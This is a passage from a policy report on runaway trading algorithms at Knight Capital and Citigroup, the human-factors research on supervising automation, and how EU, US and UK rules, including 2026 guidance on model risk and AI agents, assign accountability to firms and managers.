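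People hesitate partly because stopping also costs money. Suppose disconnecting SMARS would have cost Knight $2 million in lost business, while taking ten minutes to diagnose a real fault would have cost about $100 million. Knight should then have disconnected first if it saw even a 2 per cent chance of a real fault. The senior staff who saw the 33 Account had reason to think the chance was much higher, but they did not know how fast they were losing money. A technician who needlessly shuts down a router carrying 1 per cent of American share trading can also expect to be blamed. Clear instructions to stop first would have removed much of that personal risk.

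At Citigroup, the algorithm sold about $100 million of shares a minute. If the execution desk had responded to the 284 alerts and the trader had cancelled within two minutes, the total would have been roughly $210 million instead of $1.4 billion. After noticing the problem, the trader took three and a half minutes to cancel the basket, which required several attempts in the order management system. At the average pace, that delay accounts for about $350 million of the sales and $12 million of the loss.

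Citigroup had already struggled to stop an algorithm in May 2021, when a software fault made its router send about 600 orders a second for a single share. The PRA found that the exchange noticed first, at 14:27. Citigroup's IT support staff got the execution desk's approval before cancelling the parent order, and they had finished by 14:45. At 600 a second, the router would have sent about 648,000 orders in those 18 minutes, three-fifths of the 1,066,493 it sent in total. Citigroup's risk staff had seen nothing, because the same fault had disabled the control that should have alerted them, and that control had been off for four months.

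### Why watching a machine is hard

In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem with having people supervise automated systems. Designers automate a task because they consider people too slow or unreliable to do it, then ask people to watch the system and take over when it fails. But Bainbridge noted that even a motivated person's attention fades within about half an hour when little is happening. If the computer decides faster than a person can, the person cannot check each decision and can only judge whether the overall result looks acceptable.

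Bainbridge also observed that people need time to understand the state of a system before they can control it. For this reason, operators in some plants came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. At Citigroup, the execution desk took over at 08:48, and the 284 alerts arrived less than nine minutes later.

Monitoring an automated system is harder for people who have other work to do at the same time. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked volunteers to steer a simulated aircraft, manage its fuel and step in when an automatic system missed an engine fault. The volunteers caught about 33 per cent of the missed faults when the system's reliability was constant, whether high or low, and about 82 per cent when it kept changing, which gave them a reason to stay wary. In a further experiment, volunteers who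 only had to monitor caught the missed faults efficiently with either kind of system. This result supports giving the monitoring of algorithms to people with no other duties, which Citigroup did not do on 2 May.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on what a machine presents and to stop looking for evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Despite their training, those doctors scored 73 per cent for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for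 the doctors whose recommendations contained no planted errors.

Something similar may have happened to the Citigroup trader, who relied on an incorrect field when others on the same screen were correct. Another, simpler explanation is that people checking their own work look for the number they expect. The FCA blames the design of the warnings and the lack of a hard block, and does not offer a psychological explanation.

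### Too many warnings, too little understanding

The evidence for alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to warnings because they see too many, is stronger. In November 2020, another trader on the same kind of desk at Citigroup had closed a warning in the same pop-up system and sent orders with unintended price limits. The trader indicated that the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. Three months earlier, the bank's internal auditors had reported that nobody in its European share-trading business was checking whether traders overrode soft blocks appropriately.

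Hospitals have measured alert fatigue more precisely than banks have. Ancker and colleagues studied 112 primary-care clinicians in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (2017). The clinicians' likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30 per cent for each extra reminder during a patient's visit. Citigroup's list of 711 warnings is far outside the range of that study, but the result suggests that the bank would have done better to show the trader a single message about the size of the basket.

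Even with fewer warnings, the people monitoring the trades would have had to work out what the warnings meant. Psychologists call this situation awareness and usually divide it into noticing what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what will happen next. Knight's senior staff noticed the positions in the 33 Account but did not understand where they came from. Citigroup's execution desk noticed a falling market and looked for an explanation in the news, although the alerts on its own screen pointed to a trader in the same firm.

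Better displays can help staff catch errors in time. In May 2018, an exchange rejected two orders from Citigroup's execution desk, one to buy and one to sell the same 3.5 million shares, because they were too large. The desk's monitoring screen neither linked the two orders nor ranked alerts by size, and staff worked through the alerts in sequence. They resubmitted part of the purchase but saw the rejected sale only after the auction had closed. The unbalanced purchase pushed up the price, and the bank lost $2.7 million when the price fell back.

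Bainbridge also worried that people lose skills they no longer use, so that they are out of practice when the automation fails. A medical study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* (2025) supports this. Doctors at four Polish clinics had begun using AI in some colonoscopies to find precancerous growths. In colonoscopies they performed without AI, the share in which they found such a growth fell from 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes may have contributed to the fall.

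Neither trading case offers clear evidence of lost skill, though Knight did lose something related, knowledge of its own code. By 2012 nobody had needed to understand Power Peg for nine years, and its name in an email meant too little to prompt anyone to act.

### What an experiment with traders found

Most of this research comes from aviation and medicine. *Non-technical skills for managing risk and performance in financial trading*, a review of studies conducted outside the laboratory, found that researchers had rarely applied such methods to trading. Experiments in which people supervise trading algorithms are also scarce. Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues ran the first one in which participants controlled the robots in a market prone to price bubbles (*Humans in charge of trading robots*, 2024).

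They recruited 137 participants at two Australian universities for 17 sessions, almost all with eight traders each. In each session, participants traded a share over 15 periods. The share paid an average dividend of 50 cents per period, so everyone could work out that its fundamental value started at $7.50 and fell by 50 cents each period. In four sessions participants traded only by hand. In the other 13 they could also launch simple robots that bought or sold at prices their owners chose. In seven of those 13 sessions, owners could stop their robots at any time. In three they had to leave a robot running until the end of the period, and in another three they also paid a penalty if they did not launch one quickly.

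The robots did not keep prices closer to the fundamental value, although the researchers had expected them to because choosing a robot forces a trader to think ahead. The average gap was 179 cents with manual trading and between 161 and 209 cents in the three robot conditions, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Sudden price surges and crashes were significantly more common than in manual trading only when traders had to use robots.

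Manual trading still had some benefit. The odds that a trade was part of a crash were about 65 per cent lower if it involved a manual order. Participants who both used robots and traded by hand earned more than the others. However, manual orders did not reduce sudden surges, and small manual orders that accepted a price already on offer made surges more likely.

Letting participants stop robots did not make prices more accurate either. They did so constantly, halting an average of 9.4 robots per period and launching 11.2. In the first such session, they launched 35 robots in the opening period, although only five were running at any one time. This switching made prices more volatile. Knight's technology team also caused a disturbance by intervening, on a much larger scale.

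The experiment differs from a trading desk in important ways. Its robots worked as their owners intended, so nobody had to detect a fault. Participants each watched only their own robot and could earn at most 80 Australian dollars in those sessions. The researchers also did not randomly assign which trades would involve manual orders, and participants may have preferred to trade by hand when a crash was unlikely anyway. The results suggest that people who are actively trading can steady a market, but they don't show whether a supervisor would have stopped SMARS.

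Small changes in an experiment's design can also alter the result. *Studies of interactions between human traders and algorithmic trading systems*, a review for the British government, re-examined experiments in which algorithms had outperformed human traders. It concluded that the algorithms' advantage might well have come from an artificial experimental design that had hardly changed since the early 1960s.

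Laboratory percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a professional would miss a fault. Professionals might miss more than experimental subjects do, because a trading desk may go years without a serious fault, whereas experimenters present several in an hour. But professionals also know their markets, have far more at stake and can ask a colleague, so they might miss fewer. The broader findings probably still apply to trading desks, since the regulators' orders describe the same problems: staff who monitor systems while doing other work, warnings that people dismiss by habit, and screens that show a symptom without its cause.

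### When people do catch errors

People often intervene successfully, but their successes seldom lead to a public investigation. *Near misses in financial trading* (2018) analysed 1,000 incidents at one trading organisation in which somebody or something had caught an error in time. Slips and lapses of memory contributed to 52 per cent of the errors, and problems with the human-computer interface to 21 per cent. Teamwork helped to prevent harm in 65 per cent of the incidents, and situation awareness in 46 per cent. The study covers only errors that the organisation caught and recorded, so it does not show what proportion got through, but it shows that colleagues who talk to each other are a safeguard. At Citigroup, a call from the execution desk to the trader could have ended the incident within minutes.

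The New York Stock Exchange sent its floor traders home for several months at the start of the pandemic and relied on electronic trading alone. Researchers who compared the market before and after the closure found that people had tended to perform trading duties more effectively, the Miami Herald reported. The comparison is less certain because the pandemic also disrupted markets in many other ways. The research covered ordinary trading, so it does not test how people respond to a runaway algorithm.

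The trader at Citigroup finally stopped the sale. At 09:07 the trader opened the risk system to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade, and knew that it should show a long position of about $1 billion. Instead it showed a large short position, which was obviously wrong. The trader also knew which order to look for and had the authority to cancel it, and the algorithm was slow enough for a cancellation to prevent most of the damage. Knight's senior staff had no expected position to compare with the 33 Account, and they faced a much faster system.

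Citigroup has since given its London desk a hard block on any basket worth more than $4 billion, which would have stopped the 2 May order at once. A $3.5 billion basket would still be below that limit, though it would be 60 times the size the trader intended. If the bank's other controls let it through, stopping it would again depend on someone who knew the intended size.

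## Whom do the conduct rules hold responsible?

Regulators penalised only companies over the events at Knight and Citigroup. The conduct rules make that the likely outcome, because they place most duties on firms. A regulator can usually prove a breach by showing that a firm's controls were inadequate, even if nobody meant to cause harm. To penalise a person for a control failure, it generally must also show that the person was responsible for the controls and personally fell short.

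### Who answers when several firms handle an order

In the EU, Article 17 of MiFID II requires an investment firm that trades by algorithm to have effective systems and risk controls. Its trading systems must be resilient, have enough capacity, stay within suitable limits and not send erroneous orders. The firm must tell its national regulator that it trades by algorithm, and the regulator can demand details of its strategies, limits and controls. These duties apply regardless of intent or loss, so a firm with no limit on the value of its orders is in breach even if it has never sent an erroneous one.

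A single trade often involves several firms, and each may assume that another has done the checking. In its February 2026 briefing, ESMA therefore set out who is responsible for compliance with RTS 6 in each such arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who answers for compliance with RTS 6 |
|---|---|
| An investment firm uses an algorithm that it bought or rented | The investment firm alone |
| One firm's algorithm generates orders and another firm executes them | The executing firm, and also the first firm if it is an investment firm trading by algorithm |
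| A supplier from outside the EU, with no EU authorisation, provides the algorithm | The EU investment firm alone |
| An authorised investment firm trades through a broker's direct electronic access | Both the client and the broker |
| A client that is not an investment firm under MiFID II trades through direct electronic access | The broker alone |

Suppose a fund in Singapore rents an algorithm from a software company in Texas and sends orders to a Paris exchange through a French broker's connection. Neither the fund nor the software company is an EU investment firm, so the French broker alone is responsible for compliance, even though it neither wrote nor chose the algorithm. If the client were an authorised firm in Amsterdam, the Dutch regulator would supervise it directly, but the French broker would still have to ensure that the client complied.

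This makes clear which firm a regulator should pursue, but that firm may know little about the software. ESMA accepts that a firm using someone else's system may not have enough control to meet every requirement itself. The firm can then rely on a contract in which the supplier promises that the system complies, but the firm still answers to the regulator if the promise proves false. ESMA also wants such contracts to give the firm access to test records and the power to suspend trading without the supplier's consent, although that power is useful only once the system is visibly going wrong.

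MiFID II leaves the choice of responsible individuals largely to national law. Article 70 requires member states to allow sanctions against members of a firm's management body and anyone else national law holds responsible. The maximum fine for an individual must be at least €5 million, and regulators must be able to ban managers from their posts. The lines of accountability that RTS 6 requires can help a regulator identify the right people, but whether they are liable may vary by country.

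### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, changes little for trading. It bans some uses, imposes strict duties on high-risk ones, requires disclosure for some others and leaves the rest alone. ESMA's briefing states that AI-based algorithmic trading is not currently on the list of high-risk uses, though the list is reviewed every year. In finance, the list covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness or price their life and health insurance.

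The classification matters for accountability because a company that uses a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Trading firms do not have that duty, although RTS 6 already requires them to have monitoring staff who can challenge traders. If a trading system is meant to deal directly with the public, the people using it may have to be told that they are dealing with AI. This requirement could apply to a chat assistant that takes a customer's orders, but it would not apply to a program that sends quotes to an exchange.

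When a trading system meets the AI Act's definition of AI, ESMA expects the firm to build the Act's requirements into its existing governance. ESMA also holds the firm responsible for explaining how AI affects its algorithms' decisions. A firm could therefore have problems with its financial regulator over a system on which the Act imposes few requirements.

### The American broker's own controls

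In the United States, the central provision is the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010. Some brokers had been letting customers send orders straight to exchanges under the broker's name without checking them first. The rule requires every broker with market access to maintain controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of that access. The controls must block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital limits, orders outside suitable limits on price or size, and apparent duplicates.

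The controls must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control. A broker that lets a customer set its own limits breaks the rule even if the customer sets them sensibly. As a narrow exception, a broker may use a written contract to hand certain regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker and is better placed to carry them out, but the first broker remains responsible for the result.

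The broker must review its controls regularly, and each year its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. Certifying does not make the chief executive liable for every failure. The SEC found Knight's 2012 certification inadequate because it did not state that the controls complied with the rule. The SEC held the company responsible for that failure too, and took no action against the chief executive.

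The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers under the SEC's supervision, adds duties for particular people. Its Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance, to designate a qualified supervisor for each type of business, and to assign a supervisor to every registered employee. An incident alone does not prove a breach, because FINRA has to show that the supervisory system was deficient, for example because nobody reviewed changes to the code.

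Since January 2017, FINRA has also required some people who work on equity-trading algorithms to register as securities traders and pass an examination. The requirement, now in Rule 1220, covers anyone at a member firm who is primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying such an algorithm, or who supervises that work day to day. A junior programmer who writes code to a lead developer's specification need not register. Registration puts a developer's name on record and requires some knowledge of securities rules, but it does not by itself make the developer liable when the algorithm fails. A software vendor's programmers usually fall outside the requirement because they do not work for a member firm.

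Under American law, the SEC has two main ways to charge a manager who did not personally break a rule. It can charge the manager with failing reasonably to supervise "another person" who committed a violation. That wording suits a rogue trader better than a faulty order router, because software is not a person. It can instead charge the manager with causing the firm's violation through an act or omission that the manager knew, or should have known, would contribute to it. For a control failure, this charge requires only negligence.

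FINRA has since turned its attention to newer systems. In its oversight report for 2027, it scrutinizes AI agents and calls on brokers to tighten their controls on AI (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*).

### The British attempt to name someone

The UK has gone furthest in making individuals responsible. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had avoided blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered banks since 2016 and most other financial firms since 2019. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which lists the parts of the business that person answers for.

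If something goes wrong in one of those areas, the manager is not automatically liable. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the regulator must prove four things:

1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
2. The person was a senior manager of the firm at the time.
3. That person was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred.
4. The person did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

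Parliament originally planned to presume senior managers guilty of misconduct unless they could show that they had taken reasonable steps. In 2016 it put the burden of proof on the regulator instead. In a case about a trading algorithm, the regulator therefore has to reconstruct what a manager knew, asked and did, often years afterwards.

The FCA had already established Citigroup's breach over the mistaken basket. If it had also tried to hold a senior manager responsible, its best evidence on the fourth point might have been that the New York desk had a hard block and London did not. It would still have needed to identify the manager whose responsibilities covered London's controls, and show that this person knew of the difference or should have discovered it. A manager who had recently commissioned a competent review of those controls and acted on its findings might still have had a good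 defence.

Below the senior managers, the certification part of the regime covers staff who could do significant harm. In algorithmic trading, these are the people who approve the deployment of an algorithm or a material change to it, and those who monitor whether its use remains compliant. The firm, not the FCA, must certify at least once a year that each is fit and proper for the job. FINRA's registration rule concentrates on the people who design algorithms, but a British developer may need no certificate if somebody else approves the algorithm.

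In July 2025 the Treasury consulted on removing certification from statute, so that regulators could replace it with something lighter.

### Who is the senior manager for AI?

The British regime has no senior manager role specifically for AI. The regulators consulted on creating one but agreed with firms that the existing arrangements were sufficient, according to FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*. AI is therefore the responsibility of the managers who run the areas that use it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects the focus at many firms to be on the chief operations function, which normally covers technology. Only banks, insurers and the largest or most complex of the other firms have to fill that post, so at a smaller principal trading firm the responsibility may fall on the chief executive or another director.

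An operations chief may understand the servers and vendor contracts but not the trading strategy, while the reverse may be true of the head of trading. If an algorithm begins to manipulate prices after retraining, each could plausibly argue that the other was responsible. A well-drafted statement of responsibilities would settle in advance which of them is.

The House of Commons Treasury Committee addressed the problem in January 2026 in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), giving the FCA until the end of the year to publish practical guidance. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, the guidance was to cover senior managers' accountability for harm caused through AI and the "level of assurance" expected of them. In other words, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial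 Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026), MPs wanted to know how much a manager must understand about a system.

In their April replies, the authorities largely defended the existing approach. The Treasury said existing rules already required firms to manage the risks of AI, and the FCA pointed to a 2024 document on how the senior managers regime applies to AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The Bank of England rejected the committee's charge that it was taking a "wait and see" approach, but its Financial Policy Committee had asked for further work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

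The Mills Review, which the FCA's board commissioned from Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, came out in July. Mills found that the overall framework "remains sound" (quoted in Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*). But he acknowledged, in remarks reported by Health & Protection, that the framework assumed "decisions made by people, approved by people", with named individuals accountable for them, and that AI changes this. One of the seven recommendations on the FCA's page *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) is to monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt the regulatory frameworks.

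The review is of limited use to a trading firm. It covered retail financial services and excluded wholesale markets except where they might affect retail customers, according to JD Supra's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services*. It is more relevant to brokers whose retail customers delegate trading to AI.

The FCA published its guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October. It consists of examples of good and poor practice, and governance and accountability is one of its three main areas, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). A month later, David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued that the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026).

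The FCA followed in late November with a statement on AI agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). It reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). By December 2026, the FCA had met the committee's deadline and made clear that a manager cannot pass responsibility to an AI agent. It is harder to say how much assurance a manager must obtain before relying on an agent, and examples of good practice settle that only for firms whose systems resemble the examples.

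### Which individuals have regulators punished?

No regulator is known to have sanctioned an individual over Knight or Citigroup. In two other American cases about faulty controls, the SEC acted against the firm alone. Goldman Sachs paid $7 million in 2015 after a software error sent thousands of mispriced options orders, and Merrill Lynch paid $12.5 million in 2016 because its limits were too loose to stop orders that disrupted the market.

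Individuals have been punished in other cases, though seldom simply for letting an algorithm run out of control.

| Case | Individuals | Conduct | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everbright Securities, China, 2013 | Four executives | Trading on undisclosed knowledge of the firm's own algorithmic error | Fines and lifetime bans from the securities market |
| Wedbush Securities, US, 2014 | Two officials | Part in the firm's breaches of the market access rule | More than $85,000 in total |
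| Michael Coscia, US, convicted 2015 | The trader who commissioned the algorithm | Spoofing and commodities fraud | Three years in prison |
| TSB Bank, UK, 2023 | Former chief information officer | Inadequate supervision of a supplier during a computer migration | £81,620 fine |

The Wedbush case is the closest to what happened at Knight, because it concerned the controls themselves. Wedbush let customers, including firms with thousands of largely anonymous overseas traders, send orders through platforms whose settings it did not exclusively control. The SEC charged the firm and two of its officials, alleging that the officials had helped cause the violations. Wedbush admitted wrongdoing and paid $2.44 million, while the officials settled without admitting or denying the findings. The case shows that the market access rule can lead to personal sanctions. It was easier to bring than a case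 over Knight would have been, because the weakness lay in how Wedbush ran a whole line of business, for which the two officials were responsible.

Everbright is closer to Knight in its facts, but the regulator punished different conduct. On 16 August 2013 a fault in the firm's arbitrage software sent out a flood of orders that briefly pushed the Shanghai share index up by more than 5 per cent. That afternoon, before disclosing the error to the market, the firm sold index futures and funds to reduce its losses. The Chinese regulator treated those sales as insider trading and banned the four executives for life. If they had waited until the firm disclosed the error before acting, there would have been no grounds for those bans.

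Coscia's case was about deliberate manipulation. He had a programmer build software that placed large orders and cancelled them before they could trade, and the prosecution's evidence included the instructions to the programmer. Such cases are a poor guide to accidents, where there may be no intention to prove.

The TSB case, though not about trading, best shows how the British regime might apply to an algorithm bought from a vendor. In 2018 the bank moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system built by a sister company, and the move left many customers unable to use their accounts. The PRA found that Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, had relied on the supplier's assurances about its readiness without doing enough to test them. The PRA did not have to show that he wrote faulty code or could have repaired it. A senior manager who accepts a vendor's word that its trading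 algorithm has passed its tests could face the same criticism.

Abarca's fine was also only about one six-hundredth of the £48.65 million that the FCA and PRA had fined the bank.

### Is it enough to fine the firm?

The FCA argues that responsibility is already clear. In announcing the Mills Review, it said that relying on existing regimes, including the one for senior managers, has been critical to keeping pace with AI. The argument is persuasive as far as firms are concerned. ESMA's allocation makes at least one firm responsible in every arrangement it describes, and the market access rule does the same for orders that reach American exchanges through a broker. No firm can escape responsibility by blaming its supplier.

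There are also good reasons to penalise firms rather than people for accidents. At Knight, developers, a technician and managers all contributed to the failure over seven years. Penalising only one of them might have been unjust, and the technician would have been the easiest to identify. Knight also suffered more than a fine, since the trading loss forced it to seek a $400 million rescue from investors within days.

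The argument is weaker for a large bank. The three fines over Citigroup's trade together came to less than 1 per cent of the group's 2024 net income of $12.7 billion. Shareholders bore that cost. The managers who had left London without a hard block for years may have lost pay or promotion, but the public has no way of knowing.

Some lawyers worry instead that the rules could be too harsh on individuals. *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reports calls for the FCA to close gaps that could leave managers "on the hook" for AI failings. Both complaints arise from uncertainty about what counts as a reasonable step, which can leave careful managers unsure whether they are safe and make it hard for a regulator to be confident of winning a case against a careless one.

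There may be few individual cases because managers have usually taken reasonable steps, or because regulators would rather settle with a firm than have a long dispute with a person who has a career to defend. More cases may be coming. Lawyers expect the FCA to act on AI failings it has detected at more than 200 financial companies, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*.

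The British standard would be very hard to apply to a trading system that learns. Its manager could argue that nobody in the same position would have foreseen what the system learned to do. The regulator could reply that a reasonable manager would not have released a system whose behaviour nobody could predict, at least not without tight limits on its orders and positions. The success of that reply would depend on what competent firms normally do with such systems, and a tribunal would still have little established practice to use as a comparison.

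## What do model-risk rules require, and which trading systems fall outside them?

A tribunal judging the manager of a learning system would want to know what competent firms normally do with such systems. For banks, the closest thing to a written account of this is the guidance on model risk, the risk of loss or bad decisions from relying on a quantitative model that is wrong or misused. This guidance covers the forecasts and estimates behind an algorithm's orders, and whether anyone had good reason to trust them, while the conduct rules mostly cover the orders themselves.

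American supervisors set the pattern for model-risk rules in April 2011 with a letter, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 they replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps most of the method but gives banks much more freedom in applying it.

### Checking a price forecast

Suppose a bank's market-making desk wants a model that predicts whether a share's price will rise or fall over the next ten minutes. The developers first state the model's purpose, such as helping to set quotes for shares in large American companies during normal trading hours. This statement guides their choice of data and tests and helps later reviewers. If the desk starts using the forecasts for small companies, whose shares trade much less, that use falls outside the stated purpose, and the bank should consider further analysis and review its controls. Under SR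 26-2, even an accurate model can carry high risk if people misuse it.

The developers then test the model on data they did not use to build it. They might build it with prices from 2022 to 2024, then test it on prices from 2025 and on companies left out of the original data. They also compare it with simpler methods and check the data, because a model accidentally trained on prices that a trader could not have known at the time would do well in testing and fail in the market.

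Validation normally comes before the model's first use. Validators examine its conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design and assumptions suit its purpose. They might ask why recent trades should predict the next ten minutes, and whether the reason would still hold in a crisis. A neural network may have no theory to examine, so SR 26-2 suggests measures of interpretability or a comparison with other models instead. It does not require a separate validation department, because it gives more weight to the rigour of the review than to how the firm is organised.

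Effective challenge is critical review of a model, throughout its life, by experts with the independence and standing to have it changed. For example, a validator might find that a trading model's forecasts are useless in the hour after a central bank announcement. The challenge is effective if the desk must then switch the model off for that hour. If the desk carries on as before after the finding is reported, the validator had the expertise and perhaps the independence, but lacked the standing.

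Outcomes analysis compares a model's forecasts with what prices did. For example, a model might have been right 54 per cent of the time in testing, when the desk needs 52 per cent to cover its costs. In its first month, it makes 10,000 forecasts and gets 51 per cent right. If the forecasts are independent of each other, chance would rarely move the result by more than about one percentage point, so the model has almost certainly become worse. A model that made only 100 forecasts a month could fall ten points below its test result through bad luck. The bank would then need 100 months of results, more than eight years, to detect the same three-point decline with the same confidence.

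During monitoring, the bank repeats this comparison while the model is in use and looks for changes in markets, clients or data that might explain a decline in performance. It decides in advance the lowest acceptable performance and what to do when results fall below it, such as adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model.

Finally, an inventory records the models that the bank is developing or using, with enough information to understand their risks. It also helps the bank find risks that the models share. For example, ten forecasting models may each pass validation but depend on the same data feed, so a fault in the feed would make all ten wrong.

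Model-risk management does not guarantee a good forecast. SR 26-2 acknowledges that material risk can remain after rigorous validation, and it allows a bank with an urgent need to use a model before validation is complete, with closer monitoring or limits on its use. Pre-trade controls remain the last check on orders. Model-risk management also focuses on whether a model performs as intended. If a forecast is right 54 per cent of the time but the software acting on it sends orders that mislead other traders, an analysis of the forecast's accuracy would not reveal the problem.

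### What changed in April 2026

The Federal Reserve issued SR 26-2 jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The three agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A smaller bank may still need it if its models are unusually numerous or complex, or if it does business beyond traditional community banking.

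SR 11-7 had called for a review of each model at least once a year. The new guidance leaves the timing to the bank, depending on what the model does and how often it changes. The bank also decides for itself which models are immaterial, and it may do little more than list and monitor those. There is a reasonable case for this lighter treatment, because validators are scarce and a bank that examines hundreds of minor models every year has less time for the few that could cause a large loss.

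Under SR 26-2, non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies had already adopted rules in 2021 against criticising banks merely for departing from guidance. A footnote preserves their power to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore cannot criticise a bank solely for never validating its price forecast, but has to show that the omission was unsafe or broke some other rule.

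If a manager's conduct later came into question, a lawyer could still cite SR 26-2 as a description of sound practice. The manager could reply that the agencies told banks they were free to do otherwise.

### From simple routers to AI agents

SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex method of calculation that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. The word "complex" is new. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, and it excludes deterministic rule-based software if no such theory underlies the software's design or use.

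A router that always sends an order to the venue with the best displayed price would probably fall outside model-risk rules. A router that estimates the chance of completing the order at each venue would probably fall inside them, because the estimate is statistical. The algorithm behind the flash crash of 2010 is harder to classify. It was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume. Calculating that amount takes only arithmetic, but whoever chose 9 per cent may have relied on a theory of how sales affect prices.

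A footnote in the rules excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The rules cover other AI models. The footnote does not define agentic AI, so it is unclear whether the exclusion applies to systems trained by reinforcement learning. A market-making system that learned by trial and error and sends its own orders is not generative, but a bank could argue that it is agentic because it acts. The bank could also argue that the system is not a model at all because it produces decisions rather than estimates.

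The third omission is firms other than banking organisations. A principal trading firm or hedge fund could run exactly the same forecast without being expected to follow the guidance.

| System | Does SR 26-2 cover it? | What else applies in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| A large bank's statistical price forecast | Yes | Conduct rules on the orders that result |
| A large bank's router with simple fixed rules | No | The market access rule and FINRA's supervision rule, where a broker in the group sends the orders |
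| A large bank's reinforcement-learning market maker | Probably, unless it counts as agentic | The same |
| A large bank's AI agent that sends orders | No | The same, and the bank's general duty to operate safely |
| A hedge fund's price forecast | No | The fund adviser's duties to clients, and the broker's controls |
| A retail customer's AI agent | No | The broker's controls on the customer's orders |

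The model-risk guidance would not have covered Knight's router for two separate reasons. Knight was a broker, not a bank, and Power Peg was a set of fixed instructions, not a model. The SEC still penalised Knight under the market access rule, which applies regardless of how sophisticated the software is. Manipulation is also illegal whether or not a model is involved.

Under these rules, however, a broker can meet its duty to block oversized orders without knowing whether the forecast behind an ordinary order is any good. The market access rule covers securities but not spot currency trading, in which a customer exchanges one currency for another at the current price. Neither the market access rule nor SR 26-2 would apply to a bank's AI agent trading currencies.

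### The examiners' framework for AI

The agencies knew the guidance left a gap. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied it, said the agencies would request information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

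By June, bank examiners were already asking about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, gave them a set of questions, document requests and risk tiers, as Pape reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). The same month, state attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies' exclusion of agentic AI, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026).

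On 4 November the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners, aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI. The OCC calls the technology "super intelligence", following an executive order that gave this name to what American law had called artificial intelligence. The framework covers market activities as well as lending, payments and customer service.

Unlike SR 26-2, the OCC suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given it to act, and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. Knight's router would have been high-risk by this standard, because it could send millions of orders without anyone's approval.

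The framework distinguishes review before an action from active monitoring during it. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), active monitoring requires both the authority and the "practical ability to intervene". Many of the people watching Knight's and Citigroup's systems would not have met that requirement. The framework also suggests that a bank record what an agent may do, which systems it can access and when a person must review or suspend it. It further suggests that the bank name an accountable executive and an owner for each use.

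The framework is optional. The law firm notes that it creates no enforceable standards and sets no supervisory expectations for banks. It mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. An examiner can draw good questions about a trading agent from it, but if the bank answers poorly, the examiner still has to find an unsafe practice or a broken rule. The framework also leaves out every trading firm the OCC does not supervise.

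### Two British statements

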